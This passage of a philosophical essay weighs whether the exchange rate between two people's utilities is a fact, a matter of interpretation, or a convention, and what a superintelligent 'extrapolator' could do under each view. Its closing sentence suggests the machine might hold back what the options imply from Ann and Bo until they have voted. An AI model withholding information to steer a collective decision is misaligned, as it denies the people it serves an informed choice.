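The likeness holds for the choice of a common unit. If we multiply Ann's utilities and Bo's by the same number, every comparison between them stays the same, just as one door is still taller than the other when we measure both in feet. But k relates Ann's private unit to Bo's, so choosing k is not like choosing a common unit. To find out how many of one carpenter's inches equal one of another's, we can lay their rulers side by side. Setting k by convention would be like choosing which of two doors is taller, which people did not do when they chose the meter.

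Choosing the rate k also differs from choosing a unit of length or a translation because people have opposing interests in the result. Which unit of length we adopt hardly matters to anybody, as long as we all adopt the same one. Nor does the choice of translation, since someone who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part will bring home as many rabbits as someone who takes it to mean a rabbit. But Ann gets her way if k is 1.5 and Bo gets his if k is 2, so although both benefit from settling on a rate, their interests conflict over which one. They may also start from different views about it, as Narens and Skyrms note in the case of Adam and Eve.

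We therefore need reasons beyond convenience for preferring one convention to another. The Brahmin's proposal to count himself ten times is definite, easy to apply, and consistent with all the evidence that Robbins thought anyone could produce. But it favors the Brahmin, and he can't give the other man any reason to accept it without already assuming that he himself matters more.

This suggests that people should settle on a rate before they know which disputes it will decide, because otherwise everyone will argue for the rate that favors them in the current dispute. But the Brahmin knows in advance that his rule will nearly always help him, so the rate should also depend on features anyone could have, such as hunger or illness. It shouldn't reward people for exaggerating their desires or acquiring expensive ones. And it should agree with comparisons that almost nobody doubts, such as Ng's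 comparison between being thrown into boiling water and being bitten by an ant.

Many conventions pass these tests, including both of the reference points that gave k values of 1.5 and 2. To choose between those two, we would have to decide whether plenty or a decent living is the better point at which to treat people as equals. Someone who thinks society owes people a decent living and no more will prefer the decent living, while someone who thinks it should help people get as much as possible of what they want may prefer plenty. This is an ordinary moral disagreement about what people owe one another, and it is not much like choosing a unit.

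### Work for an extrapolator

An extrapolator's job depends on which of these views is correct. If there is a true rate, the machine should try to measure it. In *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, Vlaovic (2006) argues that comparisons of utility are true because of facts about what neuroscientists call learning. He assumes the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory that desires are part of the brain's reward-learning system. On that theory, the strength of Bo's desire for coffee is a physical quantity, whether or not anyone ever measures it.

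Vlaovic separates what makes a comparison true from how people could know it, and a superintelligence might be able to solve the second problem. It would still have to establish that Schroeder's theory of desire is right, which it can't do just by measuring learning signals more accurately. If the theory is right, the machine could discover that everyone, including its builders, had been wrong about k.

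If Davidson is right, the machine should interpret people, which means judging what Ann and Bo want against a background of shared values. Davidson's interpreters use their own values, which works between people because they have so much in common. A machine with very different concerns might need to borrow a human point of view. Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, examines the idea that people compare others' utilities by simulating their minds, and thinks it might support scientifically acceptable comparisons under certain conditions. An extrapolator could simulate Ann and Bo far more accurately than any person can. But when Eve imagines Adam's disgust at tomatoes, she can compare it with her own mild disappointment because both reactions are in her mind. Separate simulations of Ann and Bo, however accurate, would not by themselves put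 both people's reactions in one mind.

The machine could instead consult models of many human observers and act where all their reasonable interpretations agree. Where the interpretations differ, it would have a range of exchange rates between people's utilities, as with partial comparability. Davidson gives no reason to expect that more interpretation would narrow that range to a single rate.

If people have to choose the rate, the machine should carry out their choice. It could still work out what each proposed convention implies for millions of decisions, including decisions that would surprise its supporters, and find out which conventions people could exploit by pretending to be more sensitive than they are. In Ann and Bo's case, treating people as equals at a decent living leads to x, while treating them as equals at plenty leads to y. The machine could tell everyone this, though it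 might be better not to tell Ann and Bo until they have voted.
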